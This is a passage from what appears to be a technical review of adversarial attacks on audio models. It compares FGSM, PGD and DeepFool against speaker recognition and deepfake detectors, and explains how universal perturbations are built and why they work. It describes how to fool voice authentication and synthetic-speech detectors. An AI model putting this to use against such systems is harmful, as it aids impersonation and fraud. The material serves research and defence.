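The PGD attacks in the table used smaller perturbations than FGSM. Assuming that PGD starts from the original recording, two steps of 0.0004 can move a sample by at most 0.0008, and three steps by at most 0.0012, while FGSM moves every sample by 0.002. If the loss were linear over this distance, FGSM would raise it at least two and a half times as much as two PGD steps, yet two PGD steps succeeded far more often.

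FGSM may do poorly here because it overshoots, in which case a shorter step in the same direction would have done better, or because the gradient changes so quickly that no single direction works well. Testing a single step of 0.0004 would distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not report this test.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bhattacharya and colleagues, who also attacked an ECAPA model on LibriSpeech voices. They allowed perturbations five times as large, yet their untargeted FGSM attack succeeded only 9.32% of the time, while Chen and colleagues got the enrolled speaker rejected 68.7% of the time. For impersonation, the success rates were 2.06% and 56.9%. Overshooting could explain part of this, since a larger step goes further past the region where the gradient is accurate. The two models may also differ in their training and in how similar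 two voices must be for the system to accept them. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report their acceptance threshold or the loss they used for FGSM on this task, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### Tests that report error rates instead

A more recent test seems to contradict the finding that extra steps help. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (Park and Kim, 2026) compared FGSM with several iterated attacks on three speaker recognition models. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Before the attacks, this rate ranged from 0.01% to 6.38% across the models. FGSM raised it to between 41.67% and 43.16%, and iterated FGSM, with 20 steps, raised it to between 42.12% and 42.36%. PGD was slightly less effective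 than FGSM on two of the three models.

The equal error rate may hide a difference between these attacks. A system that cannot tell genuine speakers from impostors has an equal error rate of 50%, so any attack that makes voices unrecognisable ends up near that value. Calculating the rate also involves resetting the decision threshold after the attack, whereas a deployed system keeps its existing threshold. FGSM matched iterated FGSM's error rate, but its perturbations were about 6 dB louder, or roughly twice the amplitude, with an SNR of about 27.6 dB against 33.5 to 33.9 dB.

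Detectors of synthetic speech again do much worse against PGD, which takes many steps, than against FGSM, which takes one. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tested twelve detectors on five collections of genuine and fake speech. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine recording and a random fake in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the six detectors that take the raw waveform, the average AUC was 0.75 without an attack, 0.35 after FGSM and 0.09 after PGD. A value below 0.5 means the detector more often rates the fake as the more genuine of the two.

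The averages hide large differences between detectors. FGSM lowered one detector's AUC from 0.71 to 0.05 and another's from 0.78 to 0.62. Uddin and colleagues tried bounds (ε) from 0.001 to 0.2 but do not state which produced these results, so readers cannot compare them with tests at a known ε. The figures for the six spectrogram detectors look unreliable because, on one collection, each detector has exactly the same scores under four different attacks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

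### Why do the rates differ so much?

The perturbation bound ε explains little of the variation in fooling rates. Bhattacharya and colleagues kept ε at 0.01 and found rates from 9% to 84%, while rates were high at 0.004 and 0.002 in the speaker recognition tests of 2020 and 2022. A larger ε lets FGSM change the audio more, but the single gradient it relies on predicts the effect of a larger change less accurately.

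The same ε can also produce a much louder perturbation, relative to the audio, in one collection than in another. At ε = 0.01, FGSM's SNR is about 14 dB for speech with a level of 0.05, but 0 dB for a quiet street recording with a level of 0.01. This may partly explain why FGSM did so well on urban scenes, where many clips may be little more than background sound. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not run the random-noise check that Neekhara and colleagues used, so loudness alone may account for part of the effect. In the experiments of Uddin and colleagues, ordinary Gaussian noise was enough to lower the average AUC of the waveform detectors from 0.75 to 0.52, more than half of the drop that FGSM caused, though the noise level for this average is again not stated.

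Another cause is the margin, or how far the correct answer is ahead of its nearest rival. When the margin is narrow, a small rise in the loss is enough to change the decision. The clearest evidence comes from *AS2T*, which compares outsiders with enrolled speakers under the same model, bound and loss. FGSM made an outsider's voice pass as the least similar enrolled speaker 57.0% of the time, but did so with an enrolled speaker's voice only 1.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that an enrolled speaker's own score is far above all the others, while an outsider's scores are all similar.

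Margins probably also contribute to the gap between the two environmental tasks. Both tests used CNN14 with ten classes and the same ε, yet FGSM succeeded on 44.86% of UrbanSound8K clips and 84.04% of urban scenes. The scene classifier was less accurate on clean recordings, and a classifier that often makes mistakes on clean recordings is likely to get many of its correct answers by only a small margin. However, nobody measured the margins in these tests, and the clips also differ in length and perhaps in level.

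A wide margin cannot fully explain FGSM's low success rate on speaker verification. PGD succeeded on 99.60% of the same recordings within the same bound, so a successful perturbation existed for almost all of them, but FGSM often failed to find it using a single gradient. A low FGSM success rate alone could therefore mean either that a model is hard to fool or that its gradient changes quickly.

Models also differ in how strongly they react to small changes. Chen and colleagues measured this for 14 speaker recognition models by summing the absolute gradient entries. Twelve of the models compare embeddings by angle, so their values are on roughly the same scale. Among these, SincNet and GE2E had values of 0.007 and 0.026, while the other ten ranged from 0.110 to 0.285.

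Chen and colleagues used these values to explain why perturbations transfer better in one direction than in the other, but they also fit the results of direct attacks. At ε = 0.002, the best of FGSM and PGD with up to 30 steps reduced the accuracy of twelve of the 14 models to zero. SincNet kept an accuracy of 28.7% and GE2E kept 10.0%. The two models with the smallest gradients were therefore the only ones to survive at all. (Two models are not much of a sample, and these results do not isolate FGSM.)

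FGSM's success rate can depend as much on the attacker's choice of loss as on the model. When Chen and colleagues tried to make the closed-set system mistake an enrolled speaker for any other, FGSM succeeded on 16.7% of recordings with a loss that only lowered the true speaker's score, and on 39.1% with a loss that raised the best rival's score instead. The difference is larger in the open-set task, where the system rejects a voice with low scores. Lowering the true speaker's score there got 83.9% of recordings rejected but never made the system name another speaker. The reported success rate for this attack would therefore be 83.9% if rejections counted as successes and 0% if only wrong names did.

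Chen and colleagues compared two losses for FGSM on speaker verification and found identical success rates. The system has only one score, and both losses push it in the same direction, so their gradients differ in size but have the same signs. FGSM uses only the signs, so the attack is the same with either loss.

Having more classes makes an untargeted attack easier because there are more wrong answers to reach, but it makes a targeted attack less likely to hit its label by chance. A simple comparison between papers shows little about these effects. FGSM had a higher untargeted success rate with the 250 speakers of Shamsabadi and colleagues than with the ten in *AS2T*, but Shamsabadi and colleagues also used a different network and a perturbation bound twice as large. On Speech Commands, with 35 classes, the rate was lower than on either ten-class task. Chen and colleagues repeated their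 tests with 100 enrolled speakers and drew the same conclusions about losses and goals.

Of these causes, the attacker's goal has one of the largest effects measured on a fixed model. In the open-set test with the cross-entropy loss, FGSM succeeded in 80.1% of attempts to get an enrolled speaker rejected, 9.7% of attempts to get that speaker accepted as a randomly chosen other speaker, and 0.1% of attempts to get them accepted as the least similar one. Impersonation is harder because the chosen speaker's score must pass the threshold and exceed every other score, including the true speaker's, while rejection requires only low scores.

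Some of the bounds may apply to features instead of the waveform. Park and Kim set ε to 0.0002, which would give an SNR of about 48 dB on a waveform with a speech level of 0.05, but they report about 27.6 dB for FGSM. Their own method perturbs the power spectrum, the energy at each frequency, before converting it back into sound. If their FGSM baseline did the same, that could explain the lower SNR, and their ε would not be directly comparable to the value Bhattacharya and colleagues used, which is fifty times larger.

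## How can one perturbation fool a classifier on most inputs?

FGSM needs a new gradient for every recording, but an attacker computes a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) only once and then adds it to each input without further gradients or access to the model. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced UAPs for image classifiers, and audio researchers later adapted its algorithm.

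### The definition

Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, and let μ be the distribution from which the inputs come, such as all natural photographs. A fixed vector v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ.
2. For an input x drawn from μ, the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) is at least 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of v, where p sets the norm (2 for the Euclidean norm, ∞ for the maximum norm). In the second, δ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure, not a perturbation. If δ is 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of inputs. Abdoli and colleagues restate the same two conditions for audio.

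The second condition ignores the correct label. It also applies to the inputs as a whole, so v can meet it while hardly affecting some classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes an attack that fooled a 1,000-class image classifier on 46% of images on average, but on fewer than 20% in each of 77 classes and more than 80% in each of 37 others.

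### The greedy algorithm

Nobody can test v on every possible photograph, so the algorithm works on a finite set X of sample inputs:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next input xᵢ in X and classify xᵢ + v. If the label already differs from k(xᵢ), skip this input.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra perturbation Δvᵢ that changes the label of xᵢ + v.
4. Add Δvᵢ to v.
5. If v now exceeds the bound ξ, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't.
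6. After the last input, count how many inputs in X the current v fools. Stop if the share has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through X again.

The replacement in step 5 is called a projection. Under an L2 bound, it shrinks all the entries of v by the same factor. Under a maximum-norm bound, it clips each entry to the range from −ξ to ξ.

The algorithm is greedy because it chooses each push to fool the classifier on only the current input. A push or a projection can stop the perturbation from working on an earlier input, so one pass may not be enough.

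### DeepFool, the inner step

Step 3 requires the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated this change with DeepFool, an attack that three of them had published a year earlier (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015).

For a linear classifier with two labels and a score f(x), the shortest push has an exact formula:

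r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w,

where w is the weight vector and ‖w‖ its L2 norm. The classifier used earlier to explain FGSM had weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5) and a score of 0.075. Here ‖w‖² is 7.5, so r is −0.01 times the weights, or (−0.02, 0.01, −0.005, 0.015). Its L2 norm is 0.027. FGSM reaches the same boundary at ε = 0.015 with an L2 norm of 0.030. Under the maximum norm FGSM does better, with 0.015 against 0.02. Each method is best by the norm it minimises.

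For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, applies the formula to get the next point, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, since the steps may end exactly on the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool first estimates which boundary is nearest. For each class other than the predicted one, it divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between the gradients of those scores. Suppose one class trails the predicted class by 2 points with a gradient difference of length 4, and another trails by 3 points with a difference of length 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves the input toward the boundary with the second class, although the first has the higher score. The attacker cannot choose the label, so Papernot and colleagues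 list DeepFool only as an untargeted attack.

In the 2015 tests, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on small images, and 13 and 25 times smaller on two networks that classify large photographs.

That comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for a whole collection, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, so the most resistant images determined the perturbation size for all the others. They also measured perturbations in the L2 norm, which FGSM is not designed to keep small. In the maximum norm, which they reported only for the small images, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller by a factor of two to three. DeepFool took four to ten times as long to compute.

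### A worked example

For example, three inputs in two dimensions, A, B and C, might each have a straight boundary nearby. A changes label when the perturbation v reaches at least 0.3 along the direction (1, 0), B when it reaches at least 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8), and C when it reaches at least 0.4 along (0, 1). We find how far v reaches along a direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products.

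| Input | Reach of v beforehand | Reach needed | Push | New v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| B | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.22 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.432, 0.176) |
| C | 0.176 | 0.4 | (0, 0.224) | (0.432, 0.400) |

Without a bound, one pass gives v = (0.432, 0.400), which has length 0.589 and fools all three inputs. (It only just reaches C's boundary, and the 2% overshoot would carry it across.)

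With an L2 bound of ξ = 0.55, the first two pushes stay within the bound but the third exceeds it, so the projection multiplies both entries by 0.934. This gives v = (0.404, 0.374), which still fools A and B, but its second entry is below the 0.4 needed to fool C. If the target rate is 60%, the algorithm stops here, with two of the three inputs fooled. If the target is all three, a second pass pushes for C again and the projection undoes part of that push, leaving v at (0.391, 0.387). Further passes bring the second entry closer to 0.4, but it never reaches it.

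The vector (0.3, 0.4) fools all three and, with length 0.5, is within the bound. The algorithm finds it in one pass if C comes before B. The pushes for A and C then give (0.3, 0.4), which already reaches 0.5 along B's direction, so B needs no push.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim only to find a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. When they shuffled the images in five different ways, they got five quite different perturbations for the same network. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

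### What it did to image classifiers

In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed each perturbation on 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. The maximum-norm bound was ξ = 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The L2 bound was 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. In audio, a perturbation with 4% of the recording's norm would give an SNR of 28 dB.

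The perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the unseen images under the maximum-norm bound, and 82.0% to 90.3% under the L2 bound. The rates were at most 2.4 percentage points higher on the images used to compute them, so the perturbations generalized beyond those images.

The next table shows how well the maximum-norm perturbations transferred to other networks. For each network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to compute a perturbation, it gives the fooling rate on that network and the highest and lowest rates on the other five.

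| Computed on | Same network | Highest rate on another | Lowest rate on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% (CaffeNet) | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% (VGG-F) | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) | 45.5% (VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 46.2% (VGG-F) | 39.2% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% (VGG-19) | 55.8% (CaffeNet) |
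| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% (VGG-16) | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) |

Perturbations transferred best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer also depended on direction. A perturbation computed for VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while one computed for GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on 39.2%, the lowest rate for any pair.

With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images.

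These numbers may call for some caution, because a later rerun produced much lower ones. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the original algorithm at the same maximum-norm bound. It fooled GoogLeNet on 55.0% of images and ResNet-152 on 57.4%, compared with 78.9% and 84.0% in 2016. With 500 images, the rate on GoogLeNet was 15.9%. They do not explain the gap, which may come from fewer passes or some other difference in implementation. A researcher who uses the greedy algorithm as a baseline could therefore get a much weaker attack than the published one.

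The algorithm is also slow because it handles one image at a time and uses DeepFool, which is itself among the slower attacks (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*). The survey also describes a variant that prioritizes a push in a similar direction to the previous one over the shortest push. This raised the fooling rate by 9%, so the shortest push for one image is not the best one for the whole set.

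Most newer methods drop the separate pushes. They choose v to maximise the average loss over the whole set,

(1/n) · [J(θ, x₁ + v, y₁) + … + J(θ, xₙ + v, yₙ)], subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ,

where yᵢ is the label that the model gives to the clean input. The attacker computes the gradient of this average with respect to v on a small batch of inputs, updates v, clips it to the bound, and moves on to the next batch, much as in training a network.

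The method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025 deliberately makes the task harder. Before each update, it slightly adjusts the model and the images to lower the loss, then updates v to counteract those adjustments. Across five networks, it fooled the networks on an average of 95.9% of images, compared with an average of 82.5% in the published results for the greedy algorithm.

### Shared boundary directions

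If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a perturbation that pushed one image across its boundary would work no better than random noise on the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical image, or 40% of the image's own norm. The universal perturbation needed 4%, and DeepFool, which fits the perturbation to each image, needed about 0.27%. The universal perturbation was therefore roughly 15 times longer than an image-specific one, but still ten times shorter than random noise.

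Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the boundaries face in related directions by computing the shortest adversarial perturbation for each image in a large sample. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They collected these directions in a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The values fell quickly compared with those for random directions, so relatively few axes accounted for most of the boundary directions.

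They then compared three perturbations of CaffeNet at an L2 norm of 2,000:

| Perturbation | Images fooled |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 10% |
| Random vector from the space of the 100 strongest shared directions | 38% |
| Vector from the greedy algorithm | 85% |

The increase from 10% to 38% comes from the shared directions alone, because the second vector is otherwise random and was tested on images that were not used to find the space. The greedy algorithm does better because it searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random.

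In the worked example, a vector of length 0.5 can cross all three boundaries because those of A, B and C all face roughly up and to the right. If C's boundary faced down instead, along (0, −1), the shortest vector that crosses all three would be (1.2, −0.4), with length 1.26.

In the same experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed an FGSM perturbation for one randomly chosen image and reused it on all the others. They also tested a DeepFool perturbation from one image, the sum of the perturbations for all the images in X, and the average image. They rescaled each to various norms, and at comparable norms all four fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation.

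Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial perturbations carry over to other clean inputs and to other models. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* partly supports this, having found that its universal direction for handwritten digits was aligned with the FGSM perturbations of individual digits. But a single FGSM perturbation does not make a good UAP, because much of it is specific to the input it was computed for.

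### Flat and curved boundaries

The shared directions cannot fully explain why one perturbation fools a classifier on most inputs. If a classifier has two labels and a flat boundary, a fixed v that lowers the score flips the labels of inputs with positive scores but pushes those with negative scores further from the boundary. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) note that v therefore fools at most half of the inputs when the two classes are equally common. A linear classifier is thus a poor target for a universal perturbation, although FGSM is optimal on it.

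For flat boundaries they could prove only a weaker result, in which the attacker may choose whether to add or subtract v for each input. Suppose every input is at distance 1 from its boundary, and all the boundary directions lie in an m-dimensional space. Then some vector of length √(e·m)/δ fools the classifier on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, where e is about 2.718. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, this length is 82. On CaffeNet the universal perturbation was only about 15 times as long as the perturbation for a single image, so the guarantee is too loose to explain why such a short perturbation worked.

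A boundary that curves around the input helps the attacker much more than a flat one. If an input is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, moving it parallel to the boundary never takes it across. Suppose instead that the boundary is a circle of radius 5 centered at the origin, and the input is inside it at (0, 4). The nearest boundary point is still at distance 1, straight up, but moving the input sideways by 3 in either direction also brings it to the boundary, at (3, 4) or (-3, 4). If many inputs have boundaries that curve around them along the same direction, one fixed vector in that direction can fool the classifier on all of them, whichever way each boundary faces.

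For this case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that there is a universal vector of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, where κ measures the curvature and m is now the number of shared curved directions. The vector can be shorter when the curvature is stronger.

They tested this on a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. From 100 training images they computed the directions along which the boundary curves most on average, then drew random vectors from the space spanned by those directions. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the greedy algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the space of boundary directions, the kind that fooled CaffeNet on 38% of images, did clearly worse.

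This is strong evidence about that network. For the larger ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mostly show cross-sections of the decision boundary, which curve sharply along the universal perturbation and are nearly flat along random directions.

The curved directions also overlapped between networks, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer. Because the space contains many universal perturbations, retraining a network on a few of them leaves others that still work.

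A classifier's decision boundary can be almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Universal perturbations depend on the curved directions, whereas FGSM needs only a direction that raises the loss for one input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but this difference makes the two claims easier to reconcile than that suggests.

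### Dominant labels and features

GoogLeNet's universal perturbation moved images from many classes to the same few wrong labels. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the label that most of its images received after they added the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows within a cluster led to the same label. The algorithm is designed only to change the label, so no one chose these dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that they occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

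Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They argue that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that the network recognises these instead of the image. They ran a network on an image alone, on a perturbation alone and on the sum of the two, and compared the full lists of class scores. With universal perturbations, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation than with those for the image. With a targeted universal perturbation, the correlation with the image was close to zero. When PGD had fitted the perturbation to a single image, the image remained the stronger influence even though the label changed.

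If the image acts only as background noise to the perturbation, an attacker should be able to compute a UAP from almost any images. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted UAPs from images outside the network's training data, and these worked about as well as those computed from the original data.

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found further support. They measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few units dominate. Targeted universal perturbations hardly changed the entropy in the early layers but sharply lowered it in the deep ones, where the perturbed images behaved much like the perturbation on its own. The results were similar on all seven networks they examined.

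The two explanations may describe the same thing, because a direction that moves most images into one large region is, in effect, a feature of that region's label. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues list both explanations and judge that research on the question is still at an early stage.

The usual control experiment, which compares the perturbation with random noise, can't distinguish between these explanations either. Neekhara and colleagues found that random noise worked poorly against their speech recogniser and took this as support for the geometric explanation, but a perturbation with strong features of its own would also beat random noise.

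## How are universal perturbations built for audio?

The greedy algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues requires inputs with the same number of values, and it always adds the perturbation in the same position. This works for photographs because researchers resize every image to the same grid. Recordings have no such grid, so audio researchers had to change or replace the algorithm.

### What sound changes

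Recordings differ in length. A Speech Commands clip lasts one second, while a spoken sentence may last ten. A fixed perturbation therefore needs a rule for recordings longer or shorter than itself.

Speech also has no fixed position in time. The word in a one-second clip may begin after 0.1 or 0.4 seconds, and a live speaker can start at any moment. Distance adds to the delay. Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023) calculate in *AudioFool* that sound travelling 10 metres arrives 233 samples late at a sampling rate of 8 kHz. Much shorter delays can matter. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a 1,000 Hz tone repeats every 16 samples, so a delay of eight samples, or half a millisecond, turns its peaks into troughs. A perturbation that would have strengthened that tone in the speech then weakens it.

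Playing a perturbation through a loudspeaker adds echoes and background noise. A room impulse response describes the echoes, and is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click from the loudspeaker. Each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the sample being played and earlier ones. Suppose a perturbation equals +ε or −ε at every sample, and two echoes each arrive at 60% of the original strength. A sample of +ε that coincides with two echoes of −0.6ε reaches the microphone as −0.2ε, with its sign reversed.

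*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) adds human hearing to this list. People hear some frequencies better than others, and loud sounds mask quieter ones.

### Two methods for classifiers

In 2019, Abdoli and colleagues attacked classifiers that take recordings of a fixed length, without considering playback. Their first method keeps the greedy algorithm but no longer uses DeepFool to find the smallest change to each recording that fools the classifier. It uses an attack called decoupled direction and norm (DDN) instead. DDN gets the direction of the change from the gradient and adjusts its size separately, decreasing it after a success and increasing it after a failure. Unlike DeepFool, DDN can also aim for a chosen label, so the greedy algorithm can produce targeted perturbations.

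They ran this method on 1,000 clips from UrbanSound8K and 3,000 from Speech Commands. The bound ξ was 0.2 for untargeted attacks and 0.12 for targeted ones. Their sample values range from 0 to 1, so these bounds equal 0.4 and 0.24 on the scale from −1 to 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues used 0.01 for FGSM.

Abdoli and colleagues' second method, the penalty method, drops the separate pushes and improves one perturbation v on a batch of recordings at a time. For each recording, it minimises

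level(v) + c · G.

The level is 20 · log₁₀ of the perturbation's root-mean-square value, in decibels. G is a hinge loss, which measures how far the attack is from success. In an untargeted attack,

G = max(score of the correct label − highest other score, −κ),

where the scores are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. If the correct label scores 9 and its nearest rival 6, G is 3. Once the rival is ahead, G is negative, and it keeps falling until the lead reaches κ. A larger κ therefore produces a wider margin of error, which helps the perturbation work on new recordings but also makes it louder. For a targeted attack, G is the highest other score minus the target's score, with the same floor.

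The constant c sets the weight of attack success relative to loudness. Abdoli and colleagues set c to 0.2 and κ to 40 for untargeted attacks, and c to 0.15 and κ to 10 for targeted attacks. With c at 0.2, a one-point gain in margin offsets 0.2 dB of extra loudness.

Every perturbed sample must also stay between 0 and 1, which ordinary gradient steps do not ensure. Abdoli and colleagues therefore change variables. They convert each sample x to x′ = arctanh(2x − 1), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. (They first shrink 2x − 1 very slightly so that the result is never infinite.) They add the perturbation v′ in this stretched space and convert the sum back:

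w = ½ · (tanh(x′ + v′) + 1).

The result lies between 0 and 1 for any v′, but the same v′ changes samples with different values by different amounts. If v′ is 0.1, a sample at 0.5 (silence) rises by 0.050, while a sample at 0.9 rises by only 0.017. The perturbation is therefore only approximately a fixed signal in the waveform during the optimisation, although it is exactly fixed in the stretched space.

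Abdoli and colleagues also give a proof that the penalty method converges to a solution of the original problem, which is to find the quietest perturbation that fools the model on every recording. The proof covers only convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one, and only κ = 0. Neural networks are not convex, and none of the paper's experiments used κ = 0.

The objective has another problem, which would remain even with a convex network. As the perturbation approaches silence, its level in decibels falls towards minus infinity while the hinge loss stays finite, so the exact minimum is a silent perturbation. The proof assumes that the method finds the exact minimum at each step, so it cannot explain why the method works. In practice, the optimiser has to stop at a useful perturbation before reaching that minimum. Abdoli and colleagues stopped it once the perturbation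 fooled the model on 90% of the training recordings, or after 100 iterations.

The penalty method uses its recordings more fully than the greedy method. The greedy method skips any recording that the current perturbation already fools, so it never widens the margin on that recording. Abdoli and colleagues give this as one reason the penalty method does better with few recordings. They could run it on a single clip, with κ raised to 90.

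One update of the penalty method also needs only 100 gradients, while one greedy pass over 1,000 recordings can need 50,000, because DDN may take 50 steps per recording.

### From wrong labels to wrong transcripts

Neekhara and colleagues explain that a speech recogniser makes a decision for every frame of the recording, so there is no single boundary for a greedy algorithm to cross and DeepFool cannot be used as it is. They kept the greedy outer loop and wrote a new inner step.

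Their success condition, a character error rate above 0.5, has no useful gradient because the rate changes in jumps. Neekhara and colleagues instead raise the recogniser's usual loss (the transcription loss) on its own original transcript. For each recording that the universal perturbation v does not yet garble, they look for an extra perturbation r that minimises

c · ‖r‖² − loss(x + v + r, original transcript),

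where c, here 0.5, keeps r small. They take repeated gradient-sign steps on r, clip v + r to the bound after each one, and stop when the error rate passes 0.5. Then they add r to v and move on to the next recording.

Each step changes a sample by 5 on the 16-bit scale, so a sample can go from zero to the limit in 20 steps at the tightest bound, 100, and in 80 steps at the loosest, 400. Training used 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of English speech, but the paper does not state the total number of gradients.

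Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, also try to garble the transcript, but they do so by lowering the loss on one fixed target sentence. They argue that this makes the gradient directions more stable. Neekhara and colleagues' loss pushes the output for each recording away from a different transcript, whereas a shared target pushes every output toward the same sentence.

### FGSM on a whole dataset

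A much simpler construction applies FGSM to the average loss over a dataset. The attacker computes the gradient gᵢ for each of n clean recordings, averages these gradients, and takes one step:

v = ε · sign((g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n).

FGSM is a per-recording attack only because researchers usually compute its gradient on one recording. Computing the gradient on many recordings gives a UAP after a single step.

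A small example has three recordings of three samples each. The universal step uses the signs of the average gradient, (+, −, +).

| Recording | Gradient | Predicted rise in loss, own FGSM step | Predicted rise, universal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.8ε | 0.8ε |
| B | (−0.4, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.9ε | 0.1ε |
| C | (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.5ε | 0.3ε |
| Average | (0.067, −0.133, 0.2) | 0.73ε | 0.4ε |

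The universal step is the best step for recording A but hardly affects recording B. According to the linear approximation, no other single perturbation within the bound would raise the average loss more.

On a linear classifier with two labels, the universal step is the same as each recording's own FGSM step if the attacker wants to change only one of the labels. If the attacker wants to change both, the gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions, and they average close to zero when the labels are equally common and the classifier is equally confident about them.

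*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed) applies the one-step construction to AASIST, a synthetic speech detector. The attack is targeted, so it subtracts the step to lower the average loss on the label "real". The training recordings are all synthetic speech in one woman's voice, so they should share more structure than a mixed collection.

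Gradients from different recordings may largely cancel, especially when the recordings are not aligned. Sample 5,000 may fall in a vowel in one recording, in a consonant in another and in silence in a third. Even if two recordings have the same vowel there, the wave may be rising in one and falling in the other. If the gradients at each sample had the same size but random signs, their average over 1,000 recordings would be about 1/√1,000 of that size, or 3%. The perturbation would be just as loud as before but would raise the loss far less.

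This prediction comes from reasoning, not measurement. In the preprint, the one-step waveform perturbation never fooled AASIST. That fits the prediction, but the step may also have overshot, as FGSM sometimes does on a single recording. Fakih and colleagues come close to this idea when they average over small batches, with momentum, to offset what they call unhelpful directions.

Comparing gradients from different recordings would test the idea directly. Sun and colleagues instead compared the gradients for a speech recogniser and a speaker recognition model, and found that the cosine between them was close to zero. They took this to mean that one perturbation can attack both. The result does suggest that the two tasks do not conflict, but two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near zero.

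The obvious improvement is again to take many small steps:

vₖ₊₁ = clip(vₖ + α · sign(average gradient at vₖ)),

where the clipping keeps every sample of v between −ε and ε. This gives universal versions of BIM and PGD. The preprint used ε = 0.003 or 0.006, a step size of 0.0003 and 5,000 steps, each on a batch of eight four-second excerpts. That comes to 40,000 gradients. The preprint also includes a universal Carlini-Wagner attack, whose objective resembles that of the penalty method.

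Repeated steps may help a universal attack by making the gradients from different recordings cancel less, a benefit that does not apply to a per-recording attack. After the first step, all the recordings contain the same perturbation v. If the network responds more and more to v itself, as Zhang and colleagues found with images, the gradients should become more alike. Nobody appears to have checked this for audio.

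Most current methods are variants of this average. Sun and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three losses over 500 LibriSpeech clips: one for the recogniser, one for a group of speaker recognition models, and one for audibility. The speaker loss averages over models as well as recordings, to help the perturbation transfer. (Their equations describe projected gradient-sign steps, but their settings name Adam, a different optimiser, so it is unclear which of the two produced their results.)

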